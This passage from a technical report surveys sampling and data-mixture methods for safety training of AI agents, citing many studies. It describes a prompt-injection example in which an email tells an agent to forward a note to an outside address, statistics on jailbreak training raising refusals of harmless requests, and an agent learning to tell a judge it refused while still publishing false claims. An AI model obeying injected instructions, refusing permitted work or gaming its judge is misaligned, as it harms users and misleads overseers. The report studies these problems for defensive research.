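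| Agent's safe rate on a scenario | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Average size of scores, very large group | Average size of scores, group of eight | Average attempts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 0.28 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 95% | 34% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 20 |

*Actor-Curator* (2026) derives that the average size of the scores in a very large group is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the safe rate. In groups of eight, the signal fades faster as $p$ approaches 0 or 1 because so many groups have no signal. The last column uses the formula $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

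*DAPO* (2025) replaces prompts that the model always solves or always fails with new ones. During its training run, the number of prompts that the model always solved kept rising, so without replacements the batches would have held fewer and fewer useful prompts. But the software has to run every attempt at a prompt before it can discard that prompt, which takes a lot of compute when one attempt involves dozens of tool calls. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's pass rate first and runs only the prompts with intermediate predictions. The predictor would have little training data in a category with 100 scenarios.

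Groups with identical rewards can still change the model slightly, because many versions of GRPO penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, and found that this penalty dominated the updates. Scenarios that an agent always passes or always fails therefore mostly keep it close to the frozen copy.

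A more detailed reward can produce a signal when every attempt is unsafe, but it may be the wrong signal. Under the AgentDoG 1.5 reward described earlier, an agent that falls for an attack earns 0.5 if it completes the task and nothing if it doesn't. If the agent falls for the attack in all eight attempts, GRPO teaches it only to finish the task.

The invented pool shows how sampling by failure can go wrong. Suppose the agent has the same safe rate on every scenario within a category, as given below, and the developer sets each category's share of draws in proportion to its unsafe rate.

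| Risk category | Safe rate | Share of draws | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | 95% | 3% | 34% |
| Financial harm | 90% | 5% | 57% |
| System damage | 80% | 11% | 83% |
| Misinformation | 50% | 27% | 99% |
| Physical safety | 2% | 54% | 15% |

Physical safety gets more than half of the draws, and 85% of those draws provide no training signal. Overall, 48% of the groups are useful, compared with 58% if each category had an equal share of the draws.

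A category's average can also be misleading. Suppose the agent is safe half the time on misinformation because it always handles half of the scenarios safely and always fails at the rest. Every group then has identical rewards and provides no training signal, even though the category's average looks ideal. The software should therefore measure the signal within each group and then average over the category.

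### Choosing by failure, difficulty, progress or gradient size

Besides the failure rate, a developer can choose categories by how close their scenarios are to a 50% pass rate, how much the agent has recently improved on them, or how large their gradients are. The table shows roughly how these signals affect the sampling of different categories.

| Signal | Agent almost always fails | Agent fails about half the time | Agent is almost always safe | Judge's verdicts are random |
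|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Most draws | Many | Few | Many |
| Closeness to 50% | Few | Most | Few | Most |
| Recent progress | Few, until it starts improving | Many, if it is improving | Few | Few |
| Gradient size | Few | Most | Few | Most |

Training methods can aim for a 50% pass rate in several ways. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes methods for reasoning models that sample in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, train a second model to find prompts near 50%, or raise and lower a target difficulty as rewards change. *Learning from Failures* (2026) instead picks prompts whose pass rates fall between two limits, and returns to the whole pool when too few qualify. Any such range needs regular updating. *MATCH* (2026), a method for training tool use, criticizes earlier work for keeping the thresholds fixed while the model improved, so that the selected prompts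 gradually stopped being informative.

Of the four signals, only recent progress leads to few draws from both a hopeless category and one with a random judge. But it is noisy. With 160 attempts in each of two measurements, a safe rate near 50% will typically appear to move by four or five points even if the agent hasn't changed, so real progress in a small category may take a long time to show.

Sampling by gradient size has the best theoretical justification. He, Tian and colleagues (*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, 2026) show that the least noisy way to estimate the average gradient is to draw each scenario in proportion to its target share times the size of its gradient. They warn that the risk of failure is only a rough substitute for gradient size, because some failures are unavoidable.

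Measuring every gradient takes a lot of compute, so *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the average size of GRPO's scores instead. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards and no drift penalty, the gradient can't exceed a limit proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That limit is highest at a 50% pass rate, so sampling by gradient size may choose much the same scenarios as sampling by closeness to 50%.

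*DeliveryGym* (2026) provides some evidence that agents benefit from a training mixture that adapts to their current weaknesses. It trained an agent to make deliveries in a simulated city, with a reward that included safety. The software measured the agent's weaknesses in traffic compliance, recovery from blocked routes and coordination of orders, and chose later training shifts to target them. After 100 updates, the agent earned 18% more than one trained with uniform sampling, 14% more than one with randomly chosen targets, and 10% more than one whose mixture was based only on its initial weaknesses. But the comparison measured income, and an agent could presumably earn more without breaking fewer traffic rules.

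### A sampling loop over categories

*Self-Evolving Curriculum* and *DUMP* (2025) treat the choice of category as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which software repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoff. Adapted to risk categories, with a minimum share and a correction like those of He and colleagues, the loop looks like this:

1. Choose a target share $p_k$ for each category, and start by sampling at those shares.
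2. Pick a category, draw a random scenario from it, and run eight attempts.
3. Average the absolute values of the eight scores, which gives zero if the rewards are identical. Keep the results for each category's last 50 groups or so.
4. Average those results to get the category's payoff $s_k$. Add a small bonus if the category has had few recent draws, since its average may be out of date.
5. Set the new sampling shares to

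$$q_k = \varepsilon\, p_k + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

6. Update the model. To correct for the biased sampling, multiply the scores from category $k$ by $p_k/q_k$.
7. Every so often, test the agent on held-out scenarios from every category and on harmless tasks.

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loop favors categories with high payoffs, and $\varepsilon$ sets the minimum share. With the safe rates from the failure-sampling example, equal target shares, $\tau = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no bonus, misinformation gets 54% of the draws and physical safety gets 6%. Every category gets at least 4%, so the agent keeps practicing on dangers it already handles, and the software can detect when a category that seemed hopeless starts to improve.

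Whether to apply the correction depends on the purpose of the loop. With the correction, each misinformation score counts 0.37 times as much and each physical safety score 3.4 times as much, so every category has its target influence on average, and adaptive sampling changes only how noisy the updates are. Without it, misinformation makes up 54% of training. *Prompts Live on an Arc* likewise argues that the choice of sampler changes what training optimizes in reasoning models, even if the scores stay the same.

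A developer who wants the agent to focus on what it can currently learn should leave out the correction or apply only part of it. Large correction weights also bring back the rare large steps that loss weighting causes, though here the minimum share keeps the weights below $1/\varepsilon$, or 5. If the software replaces groups whose rewards are all identical, it also has to track how many groups each category loses, as Multi-Task GRPO does, or the actual mixture will differ from the intended one.

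No correction can restore scenarios that the training loop never samples. He and colleagues show this with a small classifier that had to learn one general rule and ten exceptions. Two training sets each contained 10 examples of exceptions and 100 ordinary examples. The first covered one exception and ten ordinary regions, and the second covered ten exceptions and one ordinary region. Accuracy on the nine exceptions missing from the first set was 45.4% with the first set and 77.2% with the second, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 92.4% to 70.8%.

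Their robot policies avoid some of this loss by keeping a frozen copy of the original policy. A model that predicts failure selects training situations for a specialist policy, and in most of the experiments it also decides when the specialist takes over. The combined systems failed 59–67% less often than the original policies in locomotion and manipulation, and 8–25% less often on benchmarks for robots that follow language instructions. A developer could keep a specialist for dangerous tasks in the same way, but the agent would have to recognize those tasks in advance.

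### Training on the hardest prompts

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a chat model learns more from the prompts it fails most often. The study used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, the researchers generated 64 responses and classified each as harmful or safe by combining the votes of three guard models. They kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe responses, which left 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller.

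They then fine-tuned each model on its own safe responses to either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In two further versions, they alternated the same prompts with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, such as long role-play requests that resemble jailbreaks.

| Training prompts | Attack success, 8B | Refusal of lookalikes, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Refusal of lookalikes, 3B |
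|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training only on jailbreaks cut attack success to 1–3%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On two test sets of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the jailbreak data was responsible for the increase.

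Adding lookalikes undid much of the damage but raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. The smaller model still refused most of the lookalikes. Gupta and colleagues suspect that telling a jailbreak from a lookalike takes a more capable model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern at a much larger scale. With the same safety data and recipe, increasing the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, although the score on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%.

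The case for choosing the hardest prompts is weaker once refusals of lookalikes are considered alongside attack success. Among models that also trained on lookalikes, using the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half lowered attack success by about three points, but raised refusal of lookalikes by 14 to 19 points on the test set in the table. This looks more like a greater tendency to refuse than a better ability to recognize what is dangerous.

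On a second set of jailbreaks, the 8B model trained on the random half and lookalikes was slightly easier to attack after training (4.4%) than before (3.2%), although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed versions as well below the original on all three safety benchmarks. All results come from a single random seed.

The mix of data may matter more than the choice of hard prompts in reinforcement learning too. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained a reasoning model on harmful prompts that included attacks aimed at its weak spots. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, balanced safety and refusal better than harmful prompts alone. For agents, this supports adding harmless lookalikes whenever the training loop samples more from a dangerous category.

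### Scenarios the agent always fails

Gupta and colleagues dropped every prompt that had no safe response, because those prompts provided no safe example to train on. This removed only five prompts for the 8B model, but it could remove most of a category like physical safety, where the safe rate is 2%. At that rate, a scenario has about a 27% chance of producing no safe attempt even in 64 tries.

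Scenarios where nearly every attempt has the same outcome may need demonstrations before reinforcement learning can help. In *CHASE* (2026), a project that trains a chat model against an automated attacker, the model usually refused plainly harmful requests and usually complied with disguised ones, so GRPO had few differences between attempts to learn from. The developers collected the occasional refusals of disguised requests for supervised fine-tuning, and generated refusals separately where there were none. The final data had equal parts of refused disguised requests, refused plain requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

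*DT-Guard* similarly divides examples by how its guard model does on three attempts at each. It skips examples the guard always gets right, adds written reasoning and supervised training for those the guard always gets wrong, and makes preference pairs from the rest. But three attempts are too few to sort examples reliably, because a guard with a 50% chance of getting an example right will get all three attempts right one time in eight.

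A scenario that a model always fails may have a bad label. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) discarded problems that a strong model failed in all 16 attempts, on the theory that many had wrong answers or unreliable rewards. A safety developer shouldn't discard such scenarios automatically, because a danger that every current model misses would produce the same result. Reading them first would separate the broken scenarios from the hard ones.

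### Turning failures into repaired examples

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FATE, a method in which an agent writes its own demonstrations by correcting its failed trajectories. In one example, an agent has to copy a flight time from an email into a travel note. The email also contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. In the corrected trajectory, the agent ignores that instruction and updates the note.

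The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, and automated checks score each trajectory for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and valid tool use.
2. For each failure, the same agent sees the task, its failed trajectory and the scores, and writes eight possible repairs.
3. The software runs the repairs from the same starting state and scores them again. It discards those that refuse too broadly, abandon the task or use tools incorrectly, and then any repair that another one beats on at least one score without being worse on the rest.
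4. The agent trains on selected repairs by supervised fine-tuning, followed by a form of GRPO that rewards a balance of all four scores.

The automated checks can detect a failure without showing the agent what to do instead, so the repairs supply a signal for scenarios where ordinary attempts all fail. After two rounds, attack success against Qwen3-8B-Instruct on held-out AgentDojo tasks fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and the model completed 39.2% of the legitimate tasks under attack, up from 13.2%. Compliance with harmful requests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. The model also refused slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

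The abstract reports these improvements as 33.5% less attack success and 82.6% less harmful compliance than "strong baselines", but both figures are relative to the untrained agent. The best baseline on AgentDojo, a filter on the agent's tools, already had an attack success rate of 55.2%. FATE improved on it mainly by completing more tasks (39.2% compared with 31.2%).

Yin and colleagues also compared different ways of building the training data:

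| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| More training without repairs | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Imitating the failed trajectories | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| One random repair per failure | 64.2% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Repairs without a second scoring | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs with the best security score | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
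| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Even random repairs helped a lot, probably because the agent could see what it had done wrong. Choosing repairs by security alone gave nearly the same attack success as the full method, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Attack success was 63.8% with one repair per failure, 54.0% with eight, and 53.2% with 16.

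The results are averages over three seeds. The figures reported for a quarter of the normal scoring budget match those for skipping the second scoring to three decimal places on all four measures, which would be surprising for separate experiments and is a reason for caution.

Training on failures didn't change which categories were weakest. On AgentHarm, harmful compliance fell from 78.1% to 15.6% for cybercrime and from 64.2% to 9.4% for illicit behavior, and all five categories kept the same order. On AgentDojo, attack success fell by about a third for every type of task, including banking (87.5% to 59.4%) and workspace tasks (77.2% to 50.0%). Categories with more failures provide more trajectories to repair, but the agent may also write fewer acceptable repairs for them. Yin and colleagues don't count the repairs from each category. They also don't compare failed scenarios with randomly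 selected ones, so the experiments are better evidence for repairing failures than for sampling by failure.

### Robust sampling over difficulty bins

A developer without reliable category labels can group scenarios by how hard they are for the current model. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, did this with about 14,000 mathematics problems. They estimated how often the model got at least one correct answer in eight attempts at each problem, and sorted the problems into ten bins by this estimate. A problem changed bins during training only after its estimate clearly crossed a boundary, so that noise didn't move it back and forth.

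The first method adapts group DRO. It tracks a smoothed average loss $S_b$ for each bin and multiplies GRPO's scores in that bin by $\exp(\eta S_b)$, up to a cap. Using an average keeps a large bin of easy problems from dominating because of its size. The second method changes the number of attempts per problem instead of the scores, keeping the overall average at four.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
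|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct. The gains are five to seven points, which the paper expresses as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. In a smaller experiment, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO using fixed groups, and 39.6% with the smoothed version. The researchers report each run at its best checkpoint and haven't tested all the components separately.

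Early in training, the weights favored bins with higher success rates than most of the data, rather than simply going to the problems that the model always failed. The loss may explain this. GRPO's scores average zero within each group, so its loss starts each update near zero for both easy and hard problems, apart from the penalty for drifting from the original model. A bin's loss is therefore a poor measure of how often the model fails, so the method doesn't protect the worst-performing bin in the usual sense.

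For the second method, Panaganti and colleagues show that the best number of attempts for a bin is proportional to the square root of its gradient variance. If the variance of a pass/fail reward is a reasonable proxy for gradient variance, a scenario with a 50% safe rate should get about 3.6 times as many attempts as one with a 2% safe rate, so this method also gives the fewest attempts to scenarios the model almost always fails.

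Safety training would need a different measure of difficulty. An agent that acts safely half the time has a 99.6% chance of at least one safe attempt in eight, so the scenario would count as solved. A better measure would be the share of safe attempts, or how often all eight are safe. Difficulty bins also don't separate types of danger. If the 100 physical safety scenarios shared a bin with 900 difficult privacy scenarios, the agent could improve its score on that bin while learning nothing about physical safety. Binning by difficulty within each risk category would avoid this, though a bin from a small category might contain only a few scenarios.

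### Fixed orders and overwriting

A developer can also set the training order in advance. Going from easy to hard particularly suits GRPO, because practice on easier scenarios may raise the rate of safe behavior on harder ones enough to produce a training signal. The evidence that this ordering works for safety is modest.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained chat models with DPO in stages, from easy to hard. On three models that already had safety training, the curriculum did at least as well as ordinary DPO on every benchmark. The largest gain was on SORRY-Bench, where Llama-3-8B's harmful response rate was 3.8%, compared with 6.7% under ordinary DPO. But five of the nine rates were already close to zero under ordinary DPO, and each result comes from one run.

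In *CRAX* (2026), which trains simulated robots, starting training with fewer hazards helped in some environments and made no difference in others. *Bench2Robust* (2026) uses a five-phase curriculum for language-model agents, moving to harder phases when diagnostic measures reach set thresholds, but the curriculum teaches agents to recover from broken tools rather than to avoid harm.

No published experiment seems to have compared different orders of risk categories in agent safety training. One intuitive order starts with common categories, to teach the agent general caution, and ends with rare ones, so that those lessons are fresh when training finishes. The risk is that later training can overwrite earlier training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a Qwen3 model's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 32.5 points after it trained on medical questions,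 but by 2.5 points when the researchers kept only the examples with moderately sized gradients.

A model can forget safety training in the same way. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model lost more of its safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Both results involve switching between very different kinds of data. Two risk categories have more in common, so switching between them may cause less forgetting, but an agent that finishes with 2,000 physical safety draws in a row could still forget some of what it learned about privacy.

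Leaving rare categories until last is also a problem because many training runs lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that ends near zero. If physical safety had 20% of the draws and they all came at the end, it would get only 1.3% of the learning rate summed over the run, and would have almost no influence on the agent.

Mixing the categories throughout training avoids both problems. Beam's developers did this in their safety reinforcement learning. One environment combined every harm category with conversations, jailbreaks and agent tasks, although their other environments each covered a single kind of task. A developer who wants an easy-to-hard order can apply it within each category and keep every category present from start to finish.

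### Categories that only look solved

A sampler uses only the rewards it receives, so a weak judge can cause it to undersample a category where the agent is still unsafe. Suppose the agent acts safely in half of the misinformation scenarios, but the judge reads only the closing message and marks 98% of attempts safe. In the sampling loop above, the category's payoff would fall from 0.93 to 0.10, the same as for a category where the agent almost always fails. Misinformation would then lose most of its draws.

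The agent can also learn to cause this error. If it earns a reward for writing that it refused, it may write that and still publish the false claim. Sampling by progress makes this worse at first, because the rising rewards look like rapid learning, so the sampler draws the category more often. Once the agent fools the judge nearly every time, the rewards stop rising and the category appears finished.

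Neither setting a minimum share nor repairing failures solves the problem. The extra draws from a minimum share get the same faulty rewards, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that repaired examples may contain subtle unsafe behavior if their automated checks miss it. Checks on the state of the environment, such as whether the agent published the post, are harder to fool than a judge that reads what the agent wrote.

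Developers should therefore audit a category before letting its share fall. If 10% of the attempts that the judge marked safe are unsafe, a random sample of 30 of those attempts has a 96% chance of including at least one unsafe attempt. Developers should read the full trajectories and keep the audit results out of the reward, so that the agent doesn't learn to pass the audit as well.

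## Mixture optimization methods from pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict trillions of words from web pages, books, code and other sources, which researchers call domains. Training a large model on every possible mixture of domains would take far too much compute, so researchers use small training runs, called proxy runs, to predict how a mixture will affect a larger run. The large run then usually keeps the same domain weights from start to finish, unlike the sampling loops in the previous section.

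A developer could treat risk categories as domains and use the same methods to search for each category's share of the training data. However, most of the evidence for these methods comes from measuring how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (2023) finds its weights with two small models. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, a later comparison of mixing methods, describe the procedure as follows:

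1. Train a small reference model on equal shares of every domain.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep measuring its excess loss over the reference model on each domain. Count negative values as zero.
3. During this run, raise the weight of domains with high excess loss, using the same kind of update as group DRO.
4. Average each domain's weight over all $T$ steps of the proxy run, which gives $\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_k^{(t)}$.
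5. Train the large model with those averages as fixed shares.

In the original experiments, the weights carried over to models 30 times larger. On the Pile, a public collection of text, they made training 2.6 times faster.

DoReMi raises a domain's weight according to the excess loss on that domain alone, so it ignores any improvement that training on one domain brings to another. This could matter a lot for agents. If privacy scenarios teach an agent to ignore instructions hidden in tool results, they may also make it less likely to cause physical harm, but DoReMi would give them no extra weight for that.

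### Fitting a function to many proxy runs

*RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a function that predicts loss from the mixture. The mixtures are random and vary widely. In one, 55% of the text came from a collection of web pages, and in another, 41% came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) lists the settings of several mixture optimization methods, including RegMix. For 17 domains, RegMix used 512 proxy models of about a million parameters each and fitted decision trees to the results. It then used the trees to predict the loss for many new random mixtures and chose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

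Data mixing laws, from Ye and colleagues (2024), replace the decision trees with an explicit formula. The loss on domain $i$ is

$$L_i(p) = c_i + b_i \exp\left(-\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$, $c_i$ is the part of the loss on domain $i$ that no mixture can remove, and $A_{ij}$ measures how much data from domain $j$ helps with domain $i$. The developer fits $c_i$ and $A_{ij}$ to the proxy runs, then searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted total loss. Ye and colleagues used 20 runs for seven domains, with models of 70 to 410 million parameters.

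As an invented example, suppose there are two risk categories, privacy and physical safety, each with $c_i = 0.2$ and $b_i = 1$. Data from each category helps that category with a strength of 3. Physical safety data also helps privacy with a strength of 1, and privacy data helps physical safety with a strength of 0.5. The best mixture is then about 40% privacy and 60% physical safety. But its total loss is only about 1% lower than that of an even split, so finding the exact optimum would hardly be worth the proxy runs.

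### Chameleon

*CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) calculates weights from the data itself. It runs samples from each domain through a model and averages the model's internal representations, which gives one vector $x_i$ per domain. Domains with similar text get similar vectors.

The vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, and $\Omega = XX^\top$ records how similar each pair of domains is. Each of the $k$ domains then gets a kernel ridge leverage score:

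$$S_i = \left[\Omega(\Omega + k\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{ii}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the calculation. A domain gets a high score if its vector is hard to reconstruct from the others, which means its content is distinctive.

Xie, Tonin and Cevher give each domain a score $S_i$, which is higher for more distinctive domains. For pretraining, they favor domains that share a lot with the rest, making each weight proportional to $\exp(1/S_i)$. For fine-tuning, they favor distinctive domains, with weights proportional to $\exp(S_i)$.

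Suppose three categories have vectors of length 1, two of them identical and the third at right angles to them, and $k\lambda = 1$. The scores are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. The distinctive category gets 37% of a fine-tuning mixture but 16% of a pretraining mixture.

The scores always lie between 0 and 1, so no category's fine-tuning weight can be more than about 2.7 times another's. With five categories, every share would fall between 8% and 41%. The method therefore can't nearly eliminate a category, but it would also have to raise a category that makes up 1% of the pool to at least 8%.

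In a fine-tuning test on seven human languages, average perplexity fell from 9.43 with equal shares to 8.58 with Chameleon's weights. On seven programming languages, it fell from 22.02 to 17.18. Perplexity improved on all 14 languages, which is surprising because some of them must have had less training than with equal shares.

A distinctive risk category isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Physical safety scenarios might stand out because their tools have unusual names, even if the agent already handles them well. Chameleon doesn't measure the agent's behavior, so it would give the same weight to a category with an unsafe rate of 5% and one with a rate of 60% if their text were equally distinctive.

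### Later comparisons with equal shares

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the earlier methods on six combinations of domains, using models with 160 million parameters. None consistently beat equal shares. The table shows changes in average perplexity relative to equal shares, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Combinations improved, out of 6 | Best change | Worst change | Extra full-length runs |
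|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 | 2 |
| Data mixing laws | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Best of the mixtures tried | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Aioli | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | 0 |

The Aioli method repeatedly measures how training on each domain changes the loss on every other domain, and adjusts the mixture during the main training run.

The formula behind data mixing laws explained 99% of the variation in loss when the researchers fitted it to larger sets of runs. But in the comparison they had only ten runs to fit it for as many as seven domains, and they expect that more would have helped. Shortening the proxy runs made the results much worse. When all the proxy runs together used half the steps of one full run, data mixing laws gave a perplexity of 37.7 on the seven-domain dataset, compared with 26.4 for equal shares.

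In Xie, Tonin and Cevher's experiments, DoReMi's results also depended on the size of the final model. With mixture weights from 82-million-parameter models, its average perplexity was better than that of equal shares at 684 million parameters (23.3 against 24.2) but worse at 1.2 billion (17.2 against 16.9). RegMix had a worse average perplexity than equal shares at both sizes, partly because it was tuned for web text, on which it did best.

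Chen, Murray and colleagues had more success with data mixing laws after working out how many proxy runs the method needs. They recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ domains. With 24 domains and at least 75 runs, the exponential formula predicted results better than the alternatives, including RegMix's decision trees. They also found that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice, because the search favors mixtures whose predictions are too optimistic. Penalizing mixtures that were far from the data's original proportions gave better models.

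*Olmo 3* (2025) used the method to develop the pretraining data for the Olmo 3 family of open models, and confirmed that the method could shift the mixture toward a chosen target, such as mathematics or code.

New methods tend to outperform earlier ones in the papers that introduce them. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a different regression beat equal shares, RegMix and the exponential formula in all four settings. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, notes that existing methods are difficult to compare on equal terms. A safety developer should therefore always include equal shares as a baseline, since they need no proxy runs.

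### Supervised fine-tuning with safety as one domain

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted mixture optimization to the stage where most safety training takes place. They predict the loss on domain $i$ as

$$L_i = C_i\left(N_i + k_i M_i^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

$N_i$ is the number of training tokens from domain $i$, and $M_i$ is the number from all other domains. The term $k_i M_i^{\alpha_i}$ converts those other tokens into an equivalent amount of data from domain $i$. $E_i$ is the loss that remains however much data there is, and $C_i$ and $\beta_i$ control how fast the rest of the loss shrinks.

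To fit the formula, they train the model on equal amounts of data from every domain. They then repeat the training, changing one domain at a time to a third, half, twice or three times its original amount. In total, this takes 13 small runs for three domains and 25 for six. They then calculate which shares give the lowest total predicted loss for the planned amount of data.

The runs used for each fit vary the amount of one domain and hold all the others fixed, so $k_i M_i^{\alpha_i}$ is a single fixed number. The runs therefore can't separate $k_i$ from $\alpha_i$ or show how the help from other domains grows as their data increases. The formula also treats all other domains alike, so it can't distinguish a domain that helps from one that doesn't.

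Li, Liu and Xing compared their calculated weights with the best of 21 mixtures from a grid search, using instruction-following, mathematics and code data. They tested four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, perplexity was 0.66% higher with the calculated weights than with the best grid mixture. The test didn't include safety data.

The method reweighted six domains in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, including safety. For Llama-3.1-70B, it raised safety's share of the training tokens from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut mathematics from 57.77% to 12.81%. The table compares the result with three simpler mixtures. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

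| Mixture | Safety share | Safety perplexity | Safety score | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.65% | 2.214 | 47.4 | 86.1 | 65.3 | 61.1 |
| Equal tokens | 16.67% | 2.312 | 49.0 | 85.5 | 46.7 | 63.6 |
| Equal number of examples | 6.04% | 2.380 | 51.8 | 83.9 | 45.8 | 60.2 |
| Optimized | 25.25% | 2.231 | 52.7 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 63.8 |

The safety score rose by 5.3 points over the original mixture, but the larger share of safety data may not be the reason. With equal numbers of examples, safety data made up only 6.04% of the tokens and the score was still 51.8, and four times as much safety data added less than a point.

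Most of the increase in the overall average comes from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, where the score rose from 44.5 to 68.3 even though code's share of the data fell. Without HumanEval, the optimized mixture averages 62.9, lower than the original's 64.4. Equal token shares did almost as well as the optimized mixture on all six benchmarks.

In *DomainPilot*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on eight domains, including safety and two kinds of agent data. The method needs no separate proxy runs because it records the loss on each domain during ordinary training and fits the curve $L_i(D) = a_i D^{-\alpha_i} + b_i$, where $D$ is the number of steps. A domain gets more data if its final loss $b_i$ is high, if its loss falls slowly, or if its current loss is still well above $b_i$. Zhang plans a second stage that would measure how domains affect each other, but hasn't yet run it.

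After the adjustment, scores rose by about 2 to 4 points on four benchmarks, including a rise from 54.5 to 58.1 on one that tests function calling. However, none of the four benchmarks measures safety, and the published curve fits cover only five domains, none of which is safety.

The fits are also poor, explaining 18% to 64% of the variation in loss. For four of the five domains, $a_i$ is smaller than one ten-billionth, so the fitted curve is practically flat and its rate of decline means little. The gains may be real, but they are weak evidence for how the method chose the weights.

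Treating safety as a single domain leaves the balance inside it unchanged. If the invented pool supplied 25.25% of a fine-tuning mixture in its original proportions, physical safety would make up about 0.25% of the total. AutoMixAlign has the same limitation. A brief search found no study that optimized the weights of several harm categories against each other, so applying these methods to risk categories would be an extrapolation.

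### Whether loss predicts unsafe behavior

Most of these methods minimize loss, so they can make an agent safer only if a lower loss on safety data means fewer unsafe actions. Li, Liu and Xing's results give little reason to expect this. For Llama-3.1-70B, the original mixture had the lowest perplexity on safety data and the lowest safety score. For Qwen2.5-32B, the mixture with the highest perplexity on safety data had the best safety score. The mixture with the lowest perplexity on safety data scored best on safety only for Llama-3.1-8B.

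The mismatch was larger on Orca, another fine-tuning collection, which the researchers divided by source instead of by skill. The optimized mixture reduced Llama-3.1-70B's average perplexity from 1.668 to 1.643, but its safety score fell from 51.1 to 44.3. Li, Liu and Xing attribute this to validation data that didn't resemble the benchmarks. They recommend defining domains by task, which is closer to how risk categories work.

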